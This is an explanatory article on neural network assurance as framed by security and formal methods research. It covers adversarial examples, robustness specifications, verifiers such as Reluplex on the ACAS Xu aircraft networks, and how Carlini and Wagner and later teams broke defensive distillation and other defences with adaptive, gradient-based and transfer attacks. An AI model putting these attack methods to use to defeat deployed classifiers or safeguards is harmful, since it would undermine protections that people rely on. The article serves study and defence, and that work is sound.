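# Neural network assurance as framed by computer security and by formal methods

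## The two research communities and the terms they use

Neural network assurance is the study of whether people can rely on a neural network and what would justify that reliance. A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Two branches of computer science took up the question in earnest from about 2016. Computer security researchers study systems under attack and judge a defence by how well it withstands a competent attacker. Formal methods researchers apply mathematical proof to hardware and software. They write down exactly what a system should do, then use other programs to prove that it does or to find a case where it fails.

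*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes program verification and neural networks as two fields with "almost no bridges connecting them, until very recently", although Alan Turing helped start both. He described a simple trainable network in 1948 and proved a small factorial program correct in 1949. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to an image could make a good network misclassify it. This discovery gave security and formal methods researchers a common problem.

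### Classifiers, adversarial examples and threat models

Most of the early work concerned classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers and outputs a score for each possible label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits takes the brightness of 784 pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and outputs ten scores, one per digit. Each node of the network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

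An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong output. For example, someone might change many pixels in an image of a 7 by amounts too small to notice, so that the digit classifier reads it as a 1.

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted actions. For the digit classifier, it might describe a fraudster who wants the 7 on a cheque read as a 1, has a full copy of the network, can submit one scanned cheque, and may change each pixel by at most 0.1. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker can see inside the network, and black-box if the attacker can only send it inputs and see its outputs. A black-box attacker is weaker but can still succeed. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes a method from Papernot and colleagues in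 which the attacker queries the target, trains a substitute network on its outputs, and attacks the substitute. Inputs that fool the substitute are likely to fool the original.

### Specifications and local robustness

A specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. For example, a specification for a robot's controller could require that the network never output "right" when there is an obstacle to the right.

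Nobody can write a full specification for a digit classifier. One can prove that a factorial program is correct because factorial has a mathematical definition, but "looks like a 7" has none, so engineers train a network to recognize digits. Researchers can only specify some of the properties a good classifier should have. For example, a user of an image classifier would want the same answer despite changes in brightness, contrast, rotation or white balance. Albarghouthi sides with those in the verification community who think specification is harder than verification, because the hard part is asking the right questions.

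The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness. For a network f, an input x and a perturbation radius ε:

**for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: class(f(x′)) = class(f(x))**

In words, every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. The bars stand for a measure of distance. Under the most common measure, L∞, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 0.1 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1. Another measure, L0, counts how many pixels have changed. A drip of ink in the corner of a page is a small change under L0 because it affects few pixels, but it can be a large change under L∞ because it can alter those pixels a lot.

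The formula has two limits. It covers only one input x, so a proof for one handwritten 7 doesn't establish robustness for any other 7. It also compares the network's answers only with each other, not with the correct answers, so a network that answers "1" to everything counts as perfectly robust.

The formula is false exactly when some x′ within the radius gets a different label from x. Such an x′ is a counterexample, a concrete input that violates the specification. If the network classifies x correctly, x′ is also an adversarial example. The attacker searches for a counterexample. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a network meets a specification, and here a proof would show that no counterexample exists.

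Dreossi and colleagues fitted both activities into the standard form of a verification problem, in which a system should meet a specification in the environment where it runs. The network is the system, the attacker is the environment, and robustness is the specification. For an attack to succeed, the altered input must be admissible (pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, for example), lie within the set distance of the original, and change the network's behaviour in the way the attacker wants. The attacker may want one particular wrong label or accept any wrong label. Attacks that can produce any wrong label are easier to find and harder to defend against.

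A robustness proof keeps only one part of a threat model, the set of permitted changes. The words "for all x′" cover every altered input in range, no matter who finds it or how, so the proof doesn't need to model the attacker's knowledge, skill or computing power. Its value depends on the set of permitted changes. The theorem may well not cover a fraudster who shifts one pixel by 0.11 or scans the cheque at a slight angle.

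### Soundness and completeness

A failed attack and a failed proof both leave open whether a counterexample exists. A successful attack is easier for others to check than a successful proof, because anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once. A proof from a verifier is only as reliable as the verifier, and researchers describe verifiers by two properties.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. If a sound verifier reports that an image of a 7 is robust at radius 0.1, no image within that radius gets a different label. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property it is asked to check. For the 7, it will either prove robustness or find an image within the radius that gets a different label.

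Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. Interval arithmetic, one of the simplest methods, computes lower and upper bounds on each node's value, layer by layer. Suppose two nodes both copy an input between 0 and 1, and the output is the first node minus the second. The true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two nodes as unrelated and computes a range from −1 to 1, so it cannot confirm that the output stays below 0.5. This is a false alarm, but the computed range is still sound because it contains the true output.

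In the worst case, the time a complete verifier needs can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs in a network. Each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 39 verification methods, describes a trade-off among soundness, completeness and finishing in reasonable time. Early verifiers were sound and complete and handled small networks. Later ones commonly gave up completeness to handle larger networks.

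Rounding can also make a proof unsound without anyone noticing. Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a property that holds for exact numbers may fail when the network runs. Meng and colleagues found only a few papers that took rounding into account.

### Testing, verification and the two bounds

Goodfellow and Papernot's 2017 blog post, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, is the best-known early explanation of why security researchers, who already have attacks, should also want proofs. Both had designed attacks themselves. They used "testing" to mean running the system under several conditions and watching for defects, and "verification" to mean giving convincing grounds to believe that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of conditions, including ones nobody has tried.

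Machine learning developers have always relied on testing, measuring accuracy on held-out examples that resemble the training data. This is enough for ordinary use, but not when an attacker chooses the inputs. Testing on adversarial examples does not solve the problem, because the attacker can use examples the tester did not try. A network that withstands the fast gradient sign method, which computes an altered image in one quick step, may still be fooled by a slower attack that searches for one by numerical optimisation.

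Goodfellow and Papernot then made a more general argument. If testers find n inputs on which a system fails, they have a lower bound, because they know it fails on at least n inputs. Security needs an upper bound, an assurance that the system fails on at most some number of inputs. More testing can raise the lower bound but cannot establish an upper one. (For local robustness around a single input x, the required upper bound is zero, and a sound proof supplies it.) They quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", and summarized their own field's position in 2017 as "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test."

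Early neural network verifiers had limitations. The first, by Pulina and Tacchella in 2010, worked on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. A later one by Huang and colleagues could handle full-size image classifiers, but it relied on assumptions, such as that only some of the hidden units matter for any given input. Its guarantee was therefore not absolute, because an attacker who worked through one of the ignored units could escape detection. A third verifier, Reluplex, used solvers for linear constraints and made better use of the ReLU's simple shape.

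Their two reservations about verifying small neighbourhoods would apply even with better tools. The first is that nobody can list all the points x around which the classifier should be constant, because nobody can imagine every natural input it will receive. The second is that the neighbourhoods are somewhat arbitrary. Researchers use small balls because people agree that everything inside a small enough ball belongs to one class, but the true region in which a 7 remains a 7 is presumably larger, with an irregular shape that no one knows how to write down.

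Both reservations concern the specification, so a faster verifier would not remove them. Proving that a network has no failures within a ball around each of a thousand test images gives no bound on failures outside those balls. Extending the result to the next cheque scanned requires statistical inference from a sample, as ordinary testing does. Goodfellow and Papernot also left open whether any network could be accurate and robust enough for full verification to succeed. They suggested that partial methods closer to testing might have to suffice, modelled on fuzzing, the security practice of running a program on many generated inputs.

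One passage of the post is inconsistent with the rest. It promotes CleverHans, a library of standard attacks and defences, and claims that if a defence keeps high accuracy against one of the library's attacks, "the test conclusively shows that the defense is strong". By the post's own argument, the test shows only that the defence withstood that attack. A standard library does prevent a defence from looking good because its inventor programmed the attack badly, but it cannot replace an adaptive attack, which someone designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

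### Where each group publishes, and what it rewards

Conference reviewers strongly influence what counts as a result in computer science. The leading security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The corresponding verification conferences are Computer Aided Verification (CAV), Tools and Algorithms for the Construction and Analysis of Systems (TACAS) and Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design (FMCAD).

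A paper at a security conference needs to specify an attacker. USENIX tells authors who work on machine learning security to provide a threat model that covers the attacker, the exposed parts of the system, and the attack's generality and practicality. A robustness paper must present an adversary who deliberately degrades the system, and work mainly on robustness to noise is out of scope. Formal methods researchers take nearly the opposite view. Meng and colleagues remark that, for formal analysis, bad weather and signal noise are no different from adversarial examples. The same theorem about the same ε could therefore be in or out of scope at USENIX Security, depending on whether the paper attributes the perturbation to an attacker or to noise.

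Security reviewers also want work to be relevant to practice. In its 2026 *Call for Papers*, ACM CCS requires threat models that could plausibly occur and excludes purely theoretical machine learning work that offers no actionable security insight. It also excludes papers that only collect examples or trial-and-error probes, even if the attacks succeed. NDSS may reject a paper without review if it focuses on mathematical proof and has no implementation or evaluation. IEEE S&P lists novel attacks among its topics and requires authors who find a vulnerability to disclose it. Its topics also include formal methods and, separately, the verification of security and privacy properties of machine learning algorithms, so it welcomes proofs if they are shown to matter in practice.

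The verification conferences look for theorems, algorithms and working tools. CAV's *Call for Papers* for 2027 lists correctness, technical depth, significance, novelty, clarity and transparency as the criteria for regular papers. A tool paper need not contain new research, but its software must normally pass a separate evaluation. TACAS asks for research papers that make a principled advance in theoretical foundations, and for regular tool papers that benchmark the tool against its rivals and its own earlier versions. Neither conference asks for a description of an attacker. If a paper includes one, the specification represents it as the range of inputs over which the property must hold. FMCAD, which has its roots in hardware design, has accepted papers on neural network verification. These rules are recent, and reviewers in 2017 may have applied different ones.

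Work on neural network assurance also appeared at machine learning conferences, which published more of the verification research than security or formal methods venues did. Of the 39 works that Meng and colleagues surveyed, 19 appeared at machine learning and AI conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, according to the survey's reference list. Another 11 appeared at verification conferences, seven at CAV and none at TACAS or FMCAD. Only two appeared at security conferences. One appeared at POPL, a programming languages conference, four appeared in journals, and two were available only as preprints. The survey covers methods for proving robustness and excludes papers whose main contribution is an attack, so it understates how much security conferences published on the subject as a whole.

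Many authors moved between these venues. Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev published verifiers at S&P and NeurIPS in 2018 and at POPL and ICLR in 2019. Shiqi Wang, Suman Jana and their co-authors published two verification papers in 2018. The one at USENIX Security had "formal security analysis" in its title, and the one at NeurIPS had "formal safety analysis". Goodfellow co-authored a verification paper at NeurIPS in 2020, and Papernot is a program chair of IEEE's S&P for 2027. SaTML, a newer conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning that IEEE held for the fourth time in 2026, invites papers on attacks, defences and verification. Membership is therefore a poor way to tell the communities apart, and their standards of evidence are a better one.

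### An older precedent

The call for the 2026 CAV conference listed computer security among the "new domains" into which verification was expanding (CAV, 2025). The two fields had been close forty years earlier. In 1983 the US Department of Defense issued its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, which graded computer systems by how far users could trust them to protect sensitive information. The top class, A1, required both a proof and an attempt to defeat the system. Developers had to supply a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the system's design, and show that the design conformed to the model. They could argue less formally that the code matched the design. Evaluators tested the finished system for ways round its protections.

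An evaluator today might receive a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a bank's digit classifier, the evidence could include robustness proofs, the results of attacks and a record of past misreadings, each tied to the claim it supports.

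## Defensive distillation: a defence judged by the attack that broke it

In 2015 the security researchers Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, a defence against adversarial examples that needed no new network design and barely reduced accuracy. They presented the paper, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, at IEEE S&P in 2016. In July 2016 two researchers at Berkeley broke the defence, and their method shaped how security researchers judged later ones.

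### How the defence worked

Papernot and colleagues considered an attacker much like the cheque fraudster, who starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and wants the network to give it one particular wrong label. The attacker has the trained network, or a substitute similar enough that attacks on it also work on the original. In the experiments, the attacker could change at most 112 pixels of a digit image, about a seventh of the total, on the assumption that people would notice larger changes.

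Attackers of this kind rely on gradients. A gradient lists how fast the network's output changes with each pixel, so it shows which pixels are most worth altering. Defensive distillation was meant to make gradients small.

It does this through the softmax, the last step of most classifiers, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers call the raw scores logits. If Z(x)ᵢ is the logit for label i, the probability of that label is:

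**F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)**

T is the temperature, normally 1. A high temperature pushes the probabilities towards equality, and a low one pushes the largest towards 1. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities, known as soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
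3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had invented distillation to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot and colleagues kept the two networks the same size because they wanted resilience rather than compression. They gave two reasons to expect it. First, soft labels carry information about which classes resemble each other, which should stop the second network from fitting its training images too tightly. Second, the gradient formula contains a factor of 1/T, so a network at high temperature T responds weakly to small changes in its input. They expected the trained weights to preserve this insensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further formal analysis.

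Four of the five inventors of defensive distillation had also helped to invent the attack they tested it against, which changes an image's most influential pixels a few at a time. Distillation at temperature 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. For most CIFAR-10 images, the gradients almost disappeared. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network.

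Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might do better and left most of them to future work. But they argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because even if an attacker knew about it, "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack". In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

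### Why the gradients vanished

The first break, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), appeared in the same month and gave an explanation of the tiny gradients that was much less favourable to the defence. During training the softmax divides every logit by T, and the network compensates by producing logits about T times larger. These large logits remain when the temperature returns to 1. In their replication the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482.

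Suppose that, given an image of a 7, an ordinary network outputs a logit of 5 for "7" and 3 for "1", with the other labels far behind. The softmax then assigns "1" a probability of about 0.12, and small changes to the image change that probability noticeably. Multiplying every logit by 100 reduces the probability of "1" to about 10⁻⁸⁷, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds both this probability and its gradient to zero. The label stays the same, because it depends only on which logit is largest. The same adversarial examples can therefore still exist, even though an attacker who follows the gradient of the probabilities gets no signal.

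Carlini and Wagner repaired the old attack with three small changes. They divided the logits by T before applying the softmax, which restored the gradients, and made two adjustments to how the attack chose pixels. The modified attack reached the target label on 96.4% of distilled MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, but they warned that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

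### The attack as an optimisation problem

This result left open whether distillation helped against other kinds of change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which appeared at IEEE S&P in 2017, replaced the patched attack with a general one. The attacker has an image x and a target label t, and looks for the smallest change δ that makes the network answer t while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Optimisation software handles the condition "the network answers t" badly, because the label jumps from one value to another. So Carlini and Wagner moved the condition into the quantity to be minimised:

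**minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1**

**f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )**

The first term is the squared L2 distance, the square of the straight-line distance between the two images. The second term, f, measures how far the classifier is from choosing the target label. If the fraudster wants a 7 read as a 1, f is the amount by which the highest logit among the other labels exceeds the logit for "1", and it reaches zero when the two are equal. The constant κ is normally zero, and raising it requires the logit for "1" to exceed the others by a wider margin. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and the attack searches for the smallest c that works.

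To keep pixels in range, Carlini and Wagner wrote each altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1, and let the software vary w freely. They then rounded the pixels to the 256 brightness levels of an image file and counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. They built attacks for L0 and L∞ by solving similar problems repeatedly.

Vanishing gradients did not matter because f uses the logits and skips the softmax, where the gradients disappeared. Distillation at temperature 100 makes f about 100 times larger, which has the same effect as a larger c, and the search over c corrects for it. Using logits was not enough by itself. The original pixel-picking attack also used them but failed on distilled networks, because it gave as much weight to labels the network had no chance of choosing as to likely alternatives. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates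 for f. Cross-entropy, which earlier researchers had suggested most often, was the worst and produced changes about three times as large as the best candidate did.

The new attacks succeeded on 100% of the images, on ordinary and distilled networks alike. The average sizes of the changes, for randomly chosen target labels, were:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
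|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ (largest change to a pixel) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The sizes of the changes matter more than the 100% success rate, because Carlini and Wagner counted a change of any size as a success if it produced the target label. Papernot and colleagues allowed at most 112 changed pixels, so the two papers' success rates aren't directly comparable. But an average of 19 pixels is so far below 112 that the original claim for MNIST no longer holds. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value, which is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where it nearly doubled the L2 and L∞ changes needed. Even so, the L∞ change was only 0.023, or about six brightness levels out of 255.

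Two further experiments supported their explanation. They trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found essentially no relation between temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network (correlation −0.05), although the older attack failed more often as the temperature rose. They also attacked an ordinary network, using κ to demand a wide margin, and tried the resulting images on a distilled network. With κ at 40, practically all of them fooled it. An attacker could therefore beat the defence without using the distilled network's gradients.

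Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work against the defence, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. A later revision of the defence, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), addressed the numerical instabilities of the original, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

### What the attacker may know

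Both teams gave the attacker a copy of the trained network. Papernot and colleagues evaluated the defence with an attack that predated it, while Carlini and Wagner studied the defence and then designed an attack for it.

Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A designer can easily replace a stolen key, but not a whole design. The white-box threat model is stricter, since a distilled network has no key and the attacker sees every weight. Carlini and Wagner defended this model as realistic because an attacker without a copy of the network can attack a substitute network. The attacker may change the image only slightly. This limit stands in for the requirement that a person should still read an image of a 7 as a 7, though Carlini and Wagner conceded that no distance metric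 measures human perception perfectly.

### From one broken defence to a rule of evidence

The July 2016 paper already contained the general lesson that a designer who sees an attack fail should find out why and whether an attacker could repair it. The next defences to be tested were detectors, which try to flag adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven recent papers and broke them all with attacks designed for each. Many of the methods missed adversarial examples even when the attacker did not know about the detector.

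Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then showed, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, that the flaw in distillation was common. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, each under the threat model used in the original work on that defence.

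Athalye and colleagues found three causes, each of which an attacker can work around. Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. Other defences make random choices, so the attacker averages the gradient over many of them. A third group runs a long internal loop that makes gradients shrink or explode, so the attacker rewrites the problem to avoid the loop. One of the random defences resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

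Athalye and colleagues defined an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. For random defences, the attacker knew the probabilities but not the actual draws, so the draws served as the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle. They also rejected artificial limits on computing power, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turned these points into requirements that the threat model assume the attacker knows how the defence works and that the evaluation include adaptive attacks on the whole defence.

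In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defences whose authors tried adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS using only known techniques, although almost all thirteen had come with such an evaluation. Many authors had reused an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defence without refitting it to their own. Others had set the attack to optimise the wrong quantity. In one case the attack code left out a standard step of the algorithm.

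"Circumvented" covers a range of outcomes. Tramèr and colleagues aimed to push accuracy well below the published figure. Most of the defences dropped to the level of an undefended or baseline network, but some kept part of their robustness. They picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. However, they fixed the list before they knew the results, and all the defences had passed peer review at leading conferences.

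### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack refutes the claim it targeted, but it does not show that the underlying idea is worthless. Tramèr and colleagues said that some of the techniques might still help in another form.

An attack can fail because no image that fools the network exists within the permitted distance, or because the search was poor. The 0.45% success rate against distilled digits came from a poor search. Athalye and colleagues listed symptoms that help to tell the two apart. If the attacker may change the image without limit, the attack should always succeed, since the attacker could swap in a different picture. An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step, and an attacker who sees inside the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't. When the results of an evaluation break one of these rules, the attack is at fault. The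 results for distillation broke the last rule, since images made to fool an ordinary network also fooled the distilled network when direct attacks on it failed.

A failed attack is more informative if it passes such checks, but it still doesn't prove that the defence is robust. One of the thirteen defences used a set of detectors trained on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues thought its authors had done everything right and at first expected it to survive. Then they noticed that the published attack tried to fool all the detectors when it needed to fool only one. Their corrected attack cut accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another. They argued that further large reductions were unlikely because the defence was simple and running the attack for longer from more starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They admitted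 that, without a certificate, any such judgement is empirical.

The best-known defence to withstand attack was adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims for Madry and colleagues' version, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 0.031. That figure is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, because a better attack could lower it. Goodfellow and Papernot's lower bound on failures expresses the same fact. Gradient descent can miss the smallest adversarial change, and finding it for certain requires an exact solver. Verification researchers later compared the two methods on small networks.

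People can reasonably trust a defence more after several skilled teams have tried and failed to break it. How much more is a matter of judgement, because nobody knows how to convert attackers' effort into a probability that no attack exists. Both the adaptive-attack rule and this difficulty carried over to later tests of chatbot defences.

### Whether claims of security can be tested at all

The 2017 meeting of IEEE S&P also included a sceptical paper about security research as a whole, Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. It started from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific claim must risk being shown false by some observation. Herley and van Oorschot argued that people can observe a security failure but can never observe that a system is secure, because a system that has survived every attack so far may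 still fail under the next one.

The claim "this system is secure" therefore passes Popper's test, since one break refutes it. Claims that a system is insecure, or that some measure is necessary for security, fail the test. Refuting "a secure password must contain a digit" would require a password without digits that is known to be secure, and nobody can know that about any password. Herley and van Oorschot thought this explained why security advice accumulates, because people can learn from experience that a precaution was not enough, but never that it was unnecessary.

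By this standard the distillation episode went rather well. Papernot and colleagues gave a distance, a limit and a success rate, which made their claim precise enough for someone else to refute within months. Athalye and colleagues asked everyone to be as precise, for example by stating a defence's accuracy at a given radius against an attacker with full access. In one of their recommendations, Carlini and Wagner held that any robust defence must stop adversarial examples from transferring to it from other networks. Although this is a claim about what security requires, it follows from the definition of robustness, since a transferred example is still an adversarial example. Herley and van Oorschot allowed for necessary conditions of this kind and regarded them as restatements of the definition.

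Local robustness is a mathematical property, so a sound verifier can prove it for a given network, image and radius. But Herley and van Oorschot argued that a proof guarantees something only about a mathematical system, and that finding out whether a real system matches it requires observation. In one of their examples from cryptography, researchers had proved the security of a variant of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Others later attacked it by watching how real implementations reported errors, a behaviour the proof's model had left out.

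Herley and van Oorschot themselves called Popper's test too simple to be the final word on what counts as science. In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym argued that many common complaints that security is unscientific presume a philosophy of science that later scholars have largely modified or rejected. They would rather ask why a scientific process is giving unsatisfactory results. Tramèr and colleagues had a partial answer for defences against adversarial examples. Papers that broke defences usually printed only the final, successful attack and left out the failed attempts and the reasoning that led to it, so readers could copy the attack but had little chance to learn how to design one. Tramèr and colleagues therefore recorded each of their thirteen analyses from the first reading onwards, including their wrong guesses.

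## The ACAS Xu aircraft networks: safety properties proved by a solver

While Carlini and Wagner were breaking defences for image classifiers at Berkeley, researchers at Stanford were trying to prove that a family of neural networks for aircraft behaved as its designers intended. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, CAV 2017) described a new verifier and the results of running it on these networks, which are now the oldest standard benchmark for neural network verifiers.

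### A lookup table turned into 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. ACAS X is a newer design for such a system, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers worked out in advance how good each possible manoeuvre would be in each situation, and stored the scores in a table. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, too much for the hardware on current aircraft, so they trained neural networks to approximate it. The networks need less than three megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that they performed as well as the table in simulation.

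Each network takes five numbers about two aircraft:

- ρ, the distance between them
- θ, the direction of the other aircraft, measured from this aircraft's heading
- ψ, the other aircraft's heading relative to this one's
- v_own, this aircraft's speed
- v_int, the other aircraft's speed

Each network outputs five scores, one for each piece of advice. The advice can be "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second). The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score. The choice of network depends on the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values. This gives 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs across six hidden layers.

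Developers had tested collision avoidance systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously and a network could give a wrong answer between the tested points.

### Properties written by engineers

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Property 3 concerns a head-on encounter. If the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards this one, the network must not output "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the property is:

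**if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,**
**then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score**

An angle ψ of π, about 3.14, means that the two aircraft have exactly opposite headings.

Property 8 applies when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for another 100 seconds and the previous advice was a weak left turn. If the other aircraft is behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction, the network should either repeat "weak left" or output "clear of conflict":

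**if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200,**
**then "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score**

Both specifications are partial. In the situation property 3 describes, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and would meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn to help much. The property rules out a gross error but does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other.

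*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) counts nine properties and attributes them to the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software. Two designers of the networks, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, also co-wrote *Reluplex*. None of the ten properties in that paper involves an attacker. Katz and colleagues call the other aircraft the "intruder", but this is the aviation term for any aircraft that comes close. A proof of property 3 would cover a hostile pilot as well as a careless one, but not someone who tampers with the sensors, because the network could then give advice that suits the false readings rather than the real situation.

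### Two earlier verifiers

Formal methods researchers had started from the same kind of problem. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a network that predicted the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. They wanted to prove that the prediction always stayed within set limits. To make this manageable, they replaced the network's smooth activation function with a row of boxes that enclosed its curve, and had a solver check the simplified network. If the simplified network stayed within the limits, so did the real one. If the solver found a violation, they tried the same input on the real network, and if the violation was a false alarm, they repeated the check with narrower boxes.

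The network's training data included only positions within 0.35 metres of the centre. The verifier found inputs for which the network predicted a position more than 0.55 metres from the centre, and proved that no prediction exceeded 0.575 metres. Each check took less than seven seconds, but the network had only one small hidden layer.

Huang and colleagues presented *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) at the same CAV conference as *Reluplex*. They worked on image classifiers and thanked Goodfellow and Papernot for discussions. Their method searches a region around an image for changes that alter the label, working through the network layer by layer. It sometimes found adversarial examples within seconds, but the time for a full verification grew exponentially with the number of features. Katz and colleagues also objected that the method checks a finite set of points and assumes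 they represent the whole region, so a proof holds only if that assumption is correct.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex looks for a counterexample by searching for values that satisfy the limits on the inputs, the equations that link each layer to the next, and the negation of the desired property. For property 3, the negation is that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Any values that satisfy all these constraints include an input that violates the property, so if there are none, the property holds.

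Almost all of the constraints are linear, meaning that they only multiply variables by fixed numbers, add them up and compare the results. A standard algorithm called the simplex method solves linear constraints efficiently. The ReLUs are the exception, and a network with only two of them is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1, that the output is

**y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)**

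and that the specification is y ≤ 1.5. Interval arithmetic finds that each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and concludes only that y ≤ 2. This bound is too loose to prove the specification, because it ignores the fact that the two ReLUs can never both be positive. Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem:

- If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
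- If x ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Every input falls under one of these cases, so y ≤ 1 and therefore y ≤ 1.5.

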